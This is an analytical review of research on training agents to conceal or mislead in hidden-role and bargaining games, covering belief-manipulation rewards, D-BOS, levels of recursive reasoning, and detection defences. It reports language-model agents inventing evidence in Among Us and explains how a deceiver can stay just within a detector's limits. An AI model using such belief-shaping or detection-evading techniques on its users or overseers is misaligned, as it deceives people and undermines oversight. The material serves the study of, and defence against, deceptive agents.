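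### Secret teams

Carminati, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Hidden-Role Games*, describe games in which players are randomly split into two teams with opposite interests. Only the members of one team, usually the smaller, know who is on which side. Mafia (also called Werewolf) and The Resistance are well-known examples, and Avalon is a variant of The Resistance. In a five-player game of The Resistance, two spies hide among three loyal players. Each round, a leader proposes which players go on a mission, everyone votes on the proposal, and a spy who goes on the mission can sabotage it. The first side to win three missions wins the game.

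At the start, a loyal player knows that two of the other four players are spies, so it gives each of the four a 50% chance of being a spy. Every proposal, vote and sabotaged mission then changes these beliefs. A spy wants to avoid suspicion, but it also has to sabotage missions to win.

In hidden-role games such as Resistance, spies can blend in only if they know how loyal players behave. Carminati and colleagues show that if the spies had to choose their strategy first, and players could send messages, the loyal players could agree on a long password that the spies couldn't have anticipated. Announcing it would reveal each player's side. Carminati and colleagues therefore assume that the spies know the loyal players' strategy when solving these games. Under that assumption, if both sides play as well as possible, the loyal players win five-player Resistance 30% of the time.

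### A reward for misleading

Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022), in *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, give agents a bonus for actions that make observers less likely to identify their role. They call the method Bayesian Belief Manipulation. For each observer, the shaper calculates

ρ = π\*(*a* | *h*) / Σ_z π_z(*a* | *h*) P(*z*).

The numerator is the probability that a player with the shaper's true role would take action *a*, given *h*, what the observer thinks the shaper has seen. The denominator averages the same probability over all roles *z*, weighted by the observer's current belief P(*z*). Bayesian updating multiplies the observer's belief in the true role by ρ, the Bayes factor. The shaper's bonus is −log ρ, which is positive when the action lowers that belief and negative when the action raises it.

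Suppose a player is a spy, and an observer believes there is a 50% chance of this. Spies vote against a certain kind of proposal 90% of the time, and loyal players do so 30% of the time.

| Spy's vote | Probability for spies | Probability for loyal players | ρ | Observer's new belief that it is a spy | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.75 | −0.41 |
| For | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 1.39 |

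The bonus shrinks towards zero if the observer is already sure who the spy is, so the spy has no reason to waste effort on that observer. The bonus also depends on what the observer thinks the spy knows. In a shooting game, firing towards a hidden target looks suspicious only if the observer thinks the shooter can see the target.

The method assumes that observers update by Bayes' rule, that every player knows the policy that goes with each role, and that no player reasons beyond what another player believes about them. Aitchison and colleagues partly relax the assumption about policies by training a second network to predict how others expect the agent to act in each role. Training this network still requires the other agents' predictions, but the agent doesn't use the network after training.

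If observers know the spy's policy, the spy can't earn a positive bonus on average. A spy that votes against 90% of the time earns 0.9 × (−0.41) + 0.1 × 1.39, or about −0.23 per vote. It could switch to always voting for the proposal and earn 1.39 the first time, but once observers knew that spies always vote for it, ρ would be 1 / 0.85 and the bonus would be −0.16. The spy does best against informed observers by copying the loyal players and voting against 30% of the time, which earns exactly zero. A lasting positive bonus therefore means that the probabilities in the calculation don't match how the spy behaves. Observers may be relying on an outdated policy, or the shaper may have misjudged what observers think it can see.

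### What the reward changed

Aitchison and colleagues tested the bonus in Rescue the General, a game they designed for six soldiers with limited vision. Four blue soldiers try to drag a general to the edge of the map, which takes at least two of them. One red soldier tries to find and shoot the general, and one green soldier earns points by harvesting trees. Only red can see which team the soldiers around it belong to. The researchers trained four sets of agents with the bonus for red and four with no bonus. The bonus made up roughly a quarter of red's reward.

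Blue was worse at identifying roles when it trained against deceptive red players. It gave players' true roles an average probability of 0.617, compared with 0.707 when it trained against the other red players (95% confidence intervals of about ±0.08 and ±0.07). Aitchison and colleagues calculate that a blue player that knew only how many soldiers were on each team would have scored 0.659, and conclude that deception left blue worse off than if it had observed nothing. The experiment doesn't establish this, because 0.659 lies within the confidence interval around 0.617. If it were true, it would mean that blue was misinterpreting what it saw, since that couldn't happen to an observer that updated correctly.

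The bonus helped red much less in the game itself. Red's average score rose from −8.71 to −7.21, on a scale where −10 means blue rescued the general and 10 means red killed him. Red still lost most games, and blue eventually did as well against deceptive opponents as against other opponents.

Without the bonus, red never learned to deceive, although hiding its role should have helped it. Green did learn to hide its role without any bonus. Aitchison and colleagues suspect that red had started to imitate green, which made blue hostile to anyone who looked green.

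### Revealing and concealing with one formula

In *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization* (Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018), a single number determines whether an agent reveals its goal or hides it. The agent maximises

expected reward + β × I(action; goal | state),

where I measures how much its actions reveal about its goal. This measure is the average of log ρ over all the agent's goals and actions, for an observer that knows its policy and how often it has each goal. The agent reveals its goal if the designer makes β positive and hides it if β is negative.

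In one test, the agent had to reach the top-left or top-right corner of a small grid. With a positive β, it usually moved sideways at once, which showed where it was going. With a negative β, it went straight up as far as it could before turning. A second agent, which had to infer the goal by watching the first, took about 30% longer to reach that goal when the first agent was hiding it. In another game, a hiding agent sometimes took a longer route to pick up a master key that opened both doors, because picking up a key to only one door would have revealed its goal.

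An agent that reveals no information leaves the observer at its prior belief. In the voting example, a spy that copies the loyal players keeps the observer's belief at 0.5, which conceals its role without creating a new false belief. Bayesian Belief Manipulation also rewards the spy for pushing the belief down to 0.125, which is misleading in a stronger sense. Concealing and misleading are both cases of the more general problem in *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (2025), where an agent's reward depends on what an observer believes about it. Researchers have used the same framework for agents that try to make their goals easy to infer.

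### Learning which beliefs are useful

With both methods, the designer decides in advance whether the agent should reveal or conceal. Sane and colleagues want the agent to work this out from the reward it gets for playing the game. Their method, Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping or D-BOS, starts by writing the observer's update as

**b**(next) = softmax(**ℓ** + log **b**).

Here **b** lists the observer's probability for each role, and **ℓ** lists the log probability that a player in each role would take the action. Softmax raises *e* to the power of each entry and divides by the total. For a vote against the proposal, this gives 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 for spy and 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 for loyal, and dividing 0.45 by the total of 0.60 gives a 0.75 probability of spy. This is ordinary Bayesian updating, written in a form that has a simple derivative. If *b* is the new belief that the shaper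 is a spy, a small increase in the spy entry of **ℓ** raises *b* at a rate of *b*(1 − *b*). The rate is 0.19 when *b* is 0.75 but only 0.01 when *b* is 0.99, so the shaper has little influence over an observer that is nearly certain.

The shaper also trains a critic, a network that estimates the shaper's future reward from its current situation and the observers' current beliefs. The critic learns from the rewards that follow in real games. It might learn that a spy does worse when loyal players suspect it.

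To improve its policy, the shaper takes *k* consecutive recorded actions and calculates how they would change each observer's beliefs. It uses the critic to estimate the value of the final beliefs, then calculates how a small change in its policy would alter that value. Suppose the critic estimates that each 0.1 rise in suspicion lowers a spy's future reward by 0.2, a slope of −2. After one vote against the proposal, the slope with respect to the log-probability that a spy votes that way is −2 × 0.19, or about −0.38, so training makes spies less likely to do so. An agent that gained from being recognised might have a slope of +2, and the same calculation would make its revealing action more likely.

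This calculation keeps the recorded votes fixed and changes only how they would look to an observer that knew the shaper's new policy. D-BOS therefore also relies on observers knowing how each role behaves. Sane and colleagues say that observers don't have to use Bayes' rule themselves, because the belief is only the shaper's model of them. The shaper adds the correction from this calculation to an ordinary update by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method.

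The older bonus scores one action at a time, but the bonuses add up to a score for the final belief, so they are a little unfair to call it "myopic". If the spy votes against the proposal and then for a similar one, the observer's belief goes from 0.5 to 0.75 and then to 0.30. The bonuses are −0.41 and 0.92, which add up to 0.51, equal to −log(0.30 / 0.5). A learner that maximises its total reward therefore already has a reason to plan ahead. More importantly, the old bonus always rewards being less recognisable, while the critic can learn that being recognised is useful, or that it doesn't matter.

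### Errors in the shaper's model of the observer

The shaper can't see observers' beliefs, so it must estimate what each observer thinks it can see. In its "canonical" mode, D-BOS uses the shaper's own observation as the estimate. In its "estimated" mode, another network predicts a separate observation for each observer.

Errors in these estimates accumulate. Let ε be the largest error in any of the logarithms in **ℓ** at a single step. Updating *k* times is the same as adding up all the logarithms and applying softmax once, so the total error in each summed logarithm is at most *k*ε. Softmax can at most double this, so the absolute errors in the estimated belief, summed over all roles, are at most 2*k*ε. With ε = 0.1, this limit is 0.6 after three steps and 1.0 after five.

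Sane and colleagues also derive a limit on the error in the gradient that the shaper uses to change its policy:

gradient error ≤ (*C* *k* *L* / *b*²_min) × (*k* ε *G* + *L*_π *d*).

*C* depends on the number of roles and is 26 for two roles. *L* measures how sharply the critic's estimates change with beliefs, and *G* is the maximum size of the policy's gradient. *d* is the largest gap between what an observer thinks the shaper sees and the shaper's estimate of it, and *L*_π measures how strongly such a gap affects the policy's gradient. *b*_min is the smallest probability that any belief gives to any role. Planning five steps ahead instead of three multiplies the part of the limit that contains ε by 2.8. If *b*_min falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the whole limit becomes 100 times as large. In practice, the program can keep beliefs away from zero, ignore stretches that end in near-certainty and cap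 unusually large corrections.

This is a worst-case limit, so it gives a reason to be careful about long horizons but doesn't show that they will fail.

### Beliefs and learning steps

Belief updates and learning steps both fit the form of a rule *U* that changes the target's state η, so the same calculation works for a target that changes through learning. If *J* is the shaper's expected reward and θ its parameters, the chain rule gives

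d*J*/dθ = ∂*J*/∂θ + (∂η/∂θ)ᵀ ∂*J*/∂η.

To find ∂η/∂θ, the shaper differentiates *U* one step at a time:

∂η(next)/∂θ = (∂*U*/∂η)(∂η/∂θ) + ∂*U*/∂θ.

This gives D-BOS when *U* is Bayes' rule and LOLA when *U* is a gradient step. LOLA is an earlier method for shaping how an opponent learns. It needs second derivatives because its update rule already contains a gradient, whereas D-BOS needs only first derivatives.

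The shared structure follows from the chain rule, so it would hold for any target that changes smoothly, but it doesn't mean that shaping a belief is enough to control a learner. Sane and colleagues prove that a belief captures all of the shaper's influence only if the target's response to each role stays fixed. A target that is still learning may change how it responds to a player it thinks is a spy, and the shaper's play can affect that change. In their experiments, the other agents learn alongside the shaper, so the condition doesn't hold during training.

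### Win rates and their errors

Sane and colleagues compared D-BOS with ordinary PPO and with PPO plus the fixed deception bonus. The shaper played one of two spies in a five-player version of Avalon and the red soldier in Rescue-the-General. The table gives average win rates over three training runs, with standard errors.

| Method | Avalon | Rescue-the-General |
|---|---|---|
| No shaping | 0.343 ± 0.032 | 0.101 ± 0.042 |
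| Fixed deception bonus | 0.243 ± 0.098 | 0.047 ± 0.011 |
| D-BOS, 1 step | 0.363 ± 0.110 | 0.185 ± 0.073 |
| D-BOS, 3 steps | 0.423 ± 0.088 | 0.205 ± 0.138 |
| D-BOS, 5 steps | 0.413 ± 0.039 | 0.066 ± 0.016 |
| D-BOS, 1 step, estimated observations | 0.557 ± 0.048 | not reported |
| D-BOS, 3 steps, estimated observations | 0.507 ± 0.012 | not reported |

The strongest result is the mean win rate of 0.557 in Avalon. The three runs with shaping had win rates of 0.49, 0.53 and 0.65, while the best of the three runs without shaping reached 0.40. The evidence from Rescue-the-General is much weaker. The best D-BOS variant won about twice as often as PPO, but the difference of 0.104 is smaller than the standard error of the D-BOS result alone, which is 0.138.

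In Avalon, the best variant looked only one step ahead, although Sane and colleagues say the results prove the need to plan several steps ahead. Looking three steps ahead with estimated observations did slightly worse. Estimating what each observer thought the shaper could see raised the one-step win rate from 0.363 to 0.557 and accounted for most of the improvement.

They also conclude that a fixed reward for deception is brittle, because it makes agents so cautious that observers notice. In both games, agents with the fixed bonus won less often on average than agents without shaping. But the three Avalon runs with the bonus won 44%, 15% and 14% of games, and the 44% run beat every run without shaping. Aitchison and colleagues' red player also did better with the bonus than without it. It isn't clear from these results whether the bonus usually hurts, or why.

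Shaping showed little sign of helping in a third game, Coin Game. A red player gets a new role, selfish or altruistic, in every 30-step game and competes with three blue players for coins. The best D-BOS variant scored −4.23 ± 0.85, compared with −4.96 ± 0.15 without shaping. Sane and colleagues suggest that beliefs are hard to shape when roles change so often and players can signal only by moving.

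The best trained spies won 56% of games against opponents that had trained alongside them. Carminati and colleagues' calculation implies that, under very similar rules, whatever strategy the loyal players use, the spies have a reply that wins at least 70% of games. Sane and colleagues leave open whether their shaping would work on unfamiliar opponents.

### Observers that learn from past games

Opponents in later games might also learn how the shaper behaves. In *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this with an agent that travels to one of five places on a map while an observer tries to guess its destination. The observer sees about half of each journey. Afterwards it learns the true destination and the full route, and updates its neural network.

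An older method that chose ambiguous routes did well at first, but over 400 journeys it lost its advantage because the observer learned its habits. An agent that adjusted its policy after each journey also fell behind, since it was always responding to the observer's previous model. Cao and colleagues did better by also training the agent's starting policy to allow for how the observer would learn. Their agent kept the observer less certain of its destination than the other methods did, but took slightly longer routes. In a version where pirates chased the agent to its predicted destination, they caught it more often as the observer learned, though less often than they caught agents using the other methods.

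Any method that relies on misleading an observer about how a role behaves is limited, because a deceptive action stops working once the observer learns that spies use it. Concealment can last longer, because even an observer that knows the spy's policy can't identify a spy that acts exactly like a loyal player. However, the spy can't sabotage anything while it acts that way.

### Does the reward alone decide?

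Sane and colleagues say that the game's reward, rather than a built-in preference for deception, determines whether D-BOS reveals or conceals a role. This is true of the equations, where reversing the sign of the critic's slope reverses the direction in which the agent tries to move beliefs. The same program could also train a robot to make its intentions clear to people. The experiments provide less support, because they report win rates and returns, which don't directly show which way observers' beliefs moved.

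Calling the method neutral for this reason mostly shifts the question to whether the reward favors deception. Rewarding a spy for winning makes concealment worthwhile even without an explicit reward for it. The reward also doesn't determine whether an agent will learn to deceive. Aitchison and colleagues' red player had the same goal with and without the bonus but learned to deceive only with it. D-BOS gives an agent direct information about which beliefs would benefit it, which makes deception easier to learn wherever deception increases its reward. Sane and colleagues acknowledge that people could use D-BOS to train agents that systematically deceive users.

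The method also does not reward accuracy in observers' beliefs. The critic scores a belief only by the reward it brings, so an agent that reveals its role does so because revealing it brings reward. On Klenk's account, choosing a method of influence in this way makes someone a manipulator, even when the influence is informative. A defender of D-BOS could answer that ordinary reinforcement learning does not reward accuracy either, and that the critic at least makes the agent's incentives visible, because an engineer can give it different beliefs and see which ones it scores highly. That is an advantage over an agent whose incentives are spread across a large network, although it shows what the agent would gain from a belief and not whether the agent has succeeded in causing it.

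One possible solution is to reward agents for making others' beliefs more accurate. Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, did this in a version of Among Us, a game in which crewmates discuss which of them is secretly an impostor. After each message, the program recorded whom the crewmates suspected. A crewmate earned a reward if its message raised the total probability the crewmates gave to the real impostor, and the impostor earned a reward for lowering it. The full training method, which also taught crewmates to interpret messages, doubled their win rate compared with ordinary reinforcement learning.

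The work also bears on how widely such methods can be used. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) rates Bayesian Belief Manipulation as a minimal risk because it needs a fixed set of players with identifiable roles, and actions that everyone can observe. Sarkar and colleagues' agents also had a fixed list of suspects, but they influenced one another through free conversation.

The crewmates sometimes invented evidence to persuade others to vote out the right player. Their reward depended on whether the others reached the true conclusion, and a convincing lie could achieve that as well as an honest report. Sarkar and colleagues say this behaviour could be dangerous outside the game and that future training should also aim for truthfulness.

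## Misleading an agent that reasons less deeply about others

A spy that votes to look loyal is thinking about what observers will conclude, while the observers don't consider that the spy might be doing this. Aitchison and colleagues deliberately model no deeper reasoning than the spy's, because earlier research found that further layers bring little benefit. However, one extra layer can still be very valuable to an agent whose opponent doesn't have it.

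### Models inside models

Alon and colleagues number the levels of reasoning depth from −1. A level −1 agent has no model of anyone else and reacts to what happens. A level-0 agent tries to work out what others want, but it assumes they are all at level −1, so it doesn't consider what they think of it. A level-1 agent assumes that others are at level 0. It can simulate what they would infer from each of its possible actions and choose the action with the most useful result. In general, a level-*k* agent models everyone else as level *k* − 1.

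Bayesian updating only moves probability between hypotheses an agent already considers. A level-0 agent doesn't consider the hypothesis that it faces a level-1 agent, so that hypothesis keeps zero probability whatever the other agent does. The level-0 agent can't simply add the hypothesis, because a complete model of a level-1 agent includes that agent's model of the level-0 agent. The level-0 agent would therefore need a complete model of itself, which would contain another, and so on. Agents at higher levels have the same problem, because there is always a deeper level they can't model.

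Alon and colleagues conclude that shallower agents are "doomed to be manipulated" by deeper ones. This is too strong, because a level-0 agent could have a hypothesis that describes what a deeper agent does, such as one generous offer followed by a run of mean ones, without explaining why. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's framework allows this, since it lets an agent model another as any computable rule for choosing actions. But the level-0 agent can't work out in advance which pattern a deeper agent would choose.

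### What counts as a deceptive policy

In the 2024 version of their paper, Alon and colleagues call a shaper's policy π† deceptive if it meets three conditions:

1. It pays. The shaper expects at least as much total reward from π† as from any other policy π, or V(π†) ≥ V(π).
2. It misleads. During some set of rounds, the target thinks that a false type θ\* is at least as likely as the shaper's true type θ†, given the history *h*, or P(θ\* | *h*) ≥ P(θ† | *h*).
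3. It costs the target reward, compared with what the target would have earned if it had reasoned deeply enough to see through the bluff.

A "type" here is what an agent wants and believes. The journal version, *ℵ-IPOMDP* (ℵ is the Hebrew letter aleph), appeared in 2026 and adds a fourth condition, that the shaper reasons more deeply than the target and so escapes detection. This makes the definition much narrower. For example, it excludes bluffing between two equally sophisticated poker players.

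The inequality in the second condition is very easy to satisfy. If the shaper's true type isn't on the target's list, the target gives it zero probability, so the target considers any false type at least as likely, even if the shaper behaves honestly. *ℵ-IPOMDP* addresses this by also comparing beliefs about what the shaper wants, which the target can represent even when it can't represent the shaper's beliefs. But a target that initially considers all types equally likely still satisfies the inequality before anyone has moved. The definition therefore depends on also requiring that the shaper knowingly "installs" the false belief.

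The third condition is a form of regret, which measures how much better the target would have done by playing differently. The target can't calculate this, because it doesn't know what a deeper agent would have done. Alon and colleagues therefore estimate it by subtracting the reward the target expected from the reward it got. The two can differ considerably. Suppose a target expects 0.5 and gets 0.1, but seeing through the bluff would have earned it only 0.3. Its regret is 0.2, while the estimate gives a loss of 0.4, because it also includes the 0.2 by which the target overestimated what it could have earned.

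### From action to belief to policy

As in Sane and colleagues' calculation, part of the effect of the shaper's policy on its reward passes through the target. *ℵ-IPOMDP* writes the part that works through the target's beliefs as

∂V/∂π_S = (∂V/∂π_T) × (∂π_T/∂b_T) × (∂b_T/∂π_S),

where V is now the shaper's future reward, π_S and π_T are the two policies, and b_T is the target's belief about the shaper. Reading from right to left, the shaper's behaviour changes the target's belief, the belief changes the target's policy, and the new policy changes the shaper's reward. If any of the three factors is zero, the shaper gains nothing by this route. A target that ignores what it sees makes the last factor zero, and a target that acts the same way whatever it believes makes the middle one zero.

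The formula doesn't require the belief to be false. If the two agents want the same thing, the shaper usually gains by telling the target something it doesn't know. The 2024 version of the paper also calls this "manipulation", although its introduction uses the word for harmful misdirection. The journal version calls it "shaping". Anyone who cites the 2024 version to show that agents manipulate each other needs to check which kind of game the passage is about. That version also calls opponent shaping "direct manipulation", because opponent shaping targets how an agent learns instead of what it perceives.

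### Posing as a random sender

Alon and colleagues demonstrate deception in a repeated ultimatum game. In each of 12 rounds, a sender has 1 unit of money and offers the receiver some of it, in steps of 0.1. If the receiver accepts, it gets the offer and the sender keeps the rest. If it refuses, both get nothing.

The level-0 receiver considers three kinds of sender. One makes offers at random. The other two each have a threshold, the least they want to keep for themselves, which is 0.1 for one and 0.5 for the other. Threshold senders start by offering almost nothing, then offer more after a refusal and less after an acceptance.

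The receiver's best response depends on the kind of sender. It should refuse a threshold sender's first few offers, giving up small amounts to push later offers higher. But it should accept whatever a random sender offers, because refusing 0.1 means losing 0.1 and doesn't change the next offer.

A level-1 sender can simulate all of this, and it wants a receiver that accepts everything, so it makes a fairly high first offer that a threshold sender would be unlikely to make. The receiver concludes that the sender is random, and the sender then cuts its offers sharply. The sender earns slightly less in the first round but recovers the loss later because the receiver stops bargaining.

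### Correct updating with a hypothesis missing

Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2024), in *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia*, study the same game with agents that nearly always choose what they consider the best action. Under their rules, a threshold sender opens with 0.1 instead of 0 only about once in 22,000 games, while a random sender does so once in 11. If the receiver starts out thinking that all three kinds are equally likely, a single opening offer of 0.1 makes it

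(1/11) / (1/11 + 2/22,000) = 99.9%

sure that the sender is random. Level-1 senders in the study opened with between 0.1 and 0.4, which was enough.

The sender then offers 0.1 eleven times in a row, but the receiver doesn't become suspicious. A random sender is equally likely to make any of the 11 possible offers in each round, so a run of identical offers is as probable as any other sequence of the same length. Each repeated 0.1 is further evidence that the sender is random rather than a threshold sender, because a threshold sender whose offer of 0.1 had succeeded would try 0 next.

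A person would probably notice the pattern, because it is easy to imagine someone doing this on purpose. Suppose the receiver had a fourth hypothesis, that the sender opens like a random one and then offers 0.1 in 90% of the remaining rounds. If, after the opening, the receiver gave this hypothesis a probability of 1% and the random sender 99%, each offer of 0.1 would multiply the odds in favour of the new hypothesis by 0.9 × 11 = 9.9. Its probability would reach about 50% after two such offers and 91% after three.

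The receiver therefore fails because the level-1 sender isn't on its list of possible senders, whereas the target in the ally game had the right hypotheses but an outdated estimate of how often enemies give gifts. This receiver uses Bayes' rule correctly and knows exactly how each sender on its list behaves, so it would identify any of them correctly. The level-1 sender exploits its absence from the list, which leaves the receiver to settle on the best of the wrong explanations. *ℵ-IPOMDP* points out that this doesn't require a random sender on the list. Any type would work if the receiver treats it better than it would treat the shaper's true type.

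### What the 40% to 70% advantage measures

*ℵ-IPOMDP* reports that a level-1 sender with a threshold of 0.1 keeps 40% more than the receiver expects, and one with a threshold of 0.5 keeps 70% more. The receiver forms this expectation while it believes the sender is probably random, so the percentages don't measure how much the sender gains over playing honestly. A random sender offers 0.5 on average. If the receiver expected an even split in every round, the two senders would keep 0.70 and 0.85.

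These figures show that the receiver's predictions were badly wrong, but not how much it lost by reasoning less deeply than the sender. The 2024 study of paranoia gives a better idea of this loss, because it also tests a level-2 receiver against the same kind of sender. This receiver recognises the false randomness and refuses low offers to pass for a receiver that won't accept less than 0.35. A sender with a threshold of 0.5 then improves its offers, but a sender with a threshold of 0.1 hardly changes them, because it was already offering more. Reasoning more deeply therefore helps the receiver, but how much it helps depends on the sender.

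### Detecting a deceiver without understanding it

Alon and colleagues' defence doesn't require the receiver to reason more deeply. Bayes' rule compares the hypotheses on the list with one another, so one of them always comes out on top. The defence asks whether any of them fits at all. For each kind of sender on its list, the receiver simulates 200 sequences of offers and applies two tests:

- **Typical behaviour.** The receiver compresses the sequence of offers with gzip, a standard program for shrinking files, and compares the result with the simulated sequences. Repetitive sequences shrink more, so a long run of identical offers stands out.
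- **Expected reward.** The receiver checks whether its total reward so far is within the range that the simulations predict.

A random sender's 12 offers total 6 on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.1. One offer of 0.4 followed by eleven of 0.1 totals 1.5, about four standard deviations below the average. The reward test can therefore reject the random hypothesis even though Bayes' rule still favours it.

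If a sender fails either test for a given type, the receiver rules that type out permanently. Once it has ruled out every type, it stops acting on its beliefs and refuses all further offers. This costs the receiver money as well, so it would make little sense against an opponent that couldn't predict it. But a level-1 sender can simulate the receiver, including this refusal, and work out in advance how much it would lose by triggering it. The defence therefore works mainly as a threat, which is credible because the sender can predict the receiver's response.

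With the defence, level-1 senders still posed as random, but they had to vary their offers and make some higher ones. In one setting, Alon and colleagues found that this cut the ratio of the sender's reward to the receiver's by more than 40%. But the ratio can fall even when both players earn less. For example, if the sender earned 9 and the receiver 3 without the defence, and refusals reduced these rewards to 3 and 1.8, the ratio would fall by 44%.

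Something like this can happen in the game. Senders with a threshold of 0.5 refused to engage under most settings, because the offers needed to avoid the alarm would have been unprofitable for them. Against senders with a threshold of 0.1, some settings barely changed the receiver's reward, while others cut it by more than half compared with having no defence. Alon and colleagues describe the overall result as fairer but possibly less lucrative.

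### False alarms

The defence does the most harm when the sender really is random. With strict settings, the receiver mistakes chance patterns for signs of trickery and stops cooperating, which leaves both players with almost nothing. The threat cannot deter a random sender, because such a sender doesn't respond to anything the receiver does.

This can easily happen with the settings used. As the algorithm is written, setting the reward test's parameter ω to 0.3 requires the receiver's total to lie between the 30th and 70th percentiles of the simulated totals. If the receiver applied this test from the first round, it would rule out a random sender whose first offer was below 0.3 or above 0.7, which covers 6 of the 11 possible offers. The receiver never restores a type it has ruled out, so later rounds could only add to the mistakes.

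The receiver can't find the best setting by practising against deceivers, because its model doesn't include them. In the simulations, no single setting worked best against all three kinds of opponent. A deceiver that understands the tests can also learn to stay just within their limits. Alon and colleagues acknowledge that the defence encourages this, and claim only that it reduces what the deceiver gains.

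Things other than deception can also set off the alarm. Alon and colleagues assume that the receiver's model is wrong only in its limited depth, so an observation that fits none of its hypotheses must come from an agent at some other level. Outside their simulations, the receiver might have a poor model of an honest partner. An unusually generous sender can also set off the alarm, because the reward test has an upper limit. They suggest changing the response in such cases, but note that a deceiver could use generosity to win trust before a final betrayal.

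### Reasoning one level deeper

A target could instead try to think further ahead than the shaper. Alon and colleagues test this in a game where one player's gain is the other's loss. One of two games is chosen at random, and the row player may know which. The column player doesn't, and neither player learns the score until the end. The table shows the row player's payoffs.

| Game and row | Left column | Middle column | Right column |
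|---|---|---|---|
| Game 1, top row | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Game 1, bottom row | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Game 2, top row | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Game 2, bottom row | 0 | 4 | 2 |

An informed row player at level −1 assumes that the columns are equally likely. In Game 1 it plays the top row, which has an average payoff of 2, compared with 2/3 for the bottom row. In Game 2 it plays the bottom row, which has the higher average payoff in that game. A level-0 column player can therefore infer the game from the row. If it sees the top row, it chooses the middle column and loses nothing.

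A level-1 row player in Game 1 starts with the bottom row, so the column player thinks it is in Game 2, chooses the left column and loses 4. But a level-2 column player expects this bluff. It chooses the right column and gains 2, because the row player had to choose the riskier row to bluff. The defence also helps here. When the row player notices that its opponent's behaviour is not typical of level 0, it switches to the row with the better worst-case payoff. In Game 1 this is the top row, which is also the honest choice, and both players get 0.

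### The buyer who feigns interest

In *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences*, Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2023) study this contest at more levels of reasoning. A buyer first walks to either an apple or an orange and eats it, gaining its value to the buyer minus the distance walked. A seller sees the choice and the distances but doesn't know how much the buyer likes each fruit. The seller then sets prices, and the buyer buys one more piece of fruit. The two fruits' values to the buyer add up to 10, as do their distances and their prices.

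Suppose the apple is 1 step away and the orange is 9 steps away, and the buyer values the apple at 0 and the orange at 10. A naive buyer walks to the orange and gains 10 − 9 = 1. The seller infers that the orange must be worth at least 9 to this buyer and charges 9, so the buyer gains only 1 more.

A level-1 buyer eats the apple instead, which costs it 1. In a simplified version without randomness in the buyer's choices, a level-0 seller infers only that the apple is worth more than 1. If the seller had no other information about the buyer's tastes, it would maximise its expected income from apples by charging 5 for an apple, which makes the price of the orange 5 as well. The buyer then gains 10 − 5 = 5 from the orange.

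| Buyer's first choice | First gain | Price of the orange | Second gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange (naive) | 1 | 9 | 1 | 2 |
| Apple (feigned interest) | −1 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

A level-2 seller expects this trick. It knows that a level-1 buyer will take a very close apple whether it likes apples or not, so it ignores that choice. If the buyer walks a long way for an apple, the seller treats this as strong evidence that the buyer likes apples, because pretending would have taken a lot of effort.

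A seller that ignores the signal avoids forming a false belief, but it still doesn't learn what the buyer really wants. In the simplified example, a sceptical seller that went back to its original beliefs would also charge 5 for each fruit.

A level-3 buyer manages only small deceptions against the sceptical seller, mainly when the two fruits are about equally far away. This suggests that each extra level brings less benefit. The computation required also grows very quickly with each level. With ten possible models of the other agent, the number of planning problems is 10 to the power of the level, so a level-3 agent has to solve 1,000 of them.

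Strouse and colleagues had to build a preference for hiding information into their agents' reward, while these buyers were rewarded only for getting fruit at low prices. Alon and colleagues say that reasoning about other minds causes deception only when the agents' interests conflict. *ℵ-IPOMDP* likewise notes that agents with shared goals have no reason to hide information.

Agents can also start to reason in this way without a programmer specifying the levels. *Readable Minds* (2026) describes poker games between agents based on language models. The agents with a memory built models of their opponents and departed from standard strategy to exploit them. All the agents could bluff, but only those with a memory bluffed because they predicted that a particular opponent would fold.

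### Too much suspicion

Deeper reasoning can also backfire. In the 2024 study of paranoia, a level-2 receiver took about five rounds to recognise a truly random sender, compared with two for a level-0 receiver, because the level-2 receiver had to consider whether the randomness was a trick.

The level-2 receiver did much worse against simple threshold senders. It models every sender as either random or level-1, and a level-1 sender would never open with an offer of almost nothing. The receiver therefore concluded that the threshold sender was random and accepted nearly everything. Threshold senders improve their offers only after a refusal, so the receiver never saw the evidence that would have corrected its belief. A level-1 sender induces the same false belief in a level-0 receiver by deceiving it, but the threshold sender was not trying to deceive anyone.

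Alon's *Theory of Mind in Partially Observed, Mixed-Motive Games* identifies two unsolved problems: having the right model of the other agent, and adjusting the depth of reasoning to suit that agent. One obvious improvement is for a level-2 agent to consider all levels below it, not just level 1. This would have helped with the threshold senders, but it would require more computation and still leave out level 3.

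### Does the shaper wrong the target?

Every agent with limited computing power fails to consider some possibilities. A chess master beats a beginner partly by making plans that the beginner hasn't thought of, and nobody considers this wrong. If it were wrong in itself to take advantage of a possibility that another agent hasn't considered, it would be hard for a more capable agent to compete with a less capable one.

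Exploiting a possibility that the target doesn't consider can even help the target. Ho and colleagues' algorithm did not consider that people might be teaching it, but it learned more from people who were trying to teach than from people who were not.

The deceptive sender differs from both the chess master and these teachers because it relies on the receiver mistaking it for a different kind of player, and uses that mistake to take money the receiver might otherwise have bargained for. Its high first offer passes Ward and colleagues' test of intention, since the sender would have no reason to open high if the receiver were certain to accept everything. The simple threshold sender that the level-2 receiver misjudges fails the test, because it would make the same offers whatever the receiver believed. Both receivers lose money because neither considers the kind of sender it actually faces,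 but only the level-0 receiver is misled intentionally.

*ℵ-IPOMDP* says the level-0 receiver also deceives threshold senders when it refuses low offers to get better ones, because this gives the senders "false beliefs". But a threshold sender has no beliefs about the receiver, only a range of offers it is willing to consider. Refusing a low offer in the hope of a better one is ordinary haggling, and it works even when both sides know what is going on. If this counts as deception, the word no longer distinguishes the sender's disguise from normal bargaining.

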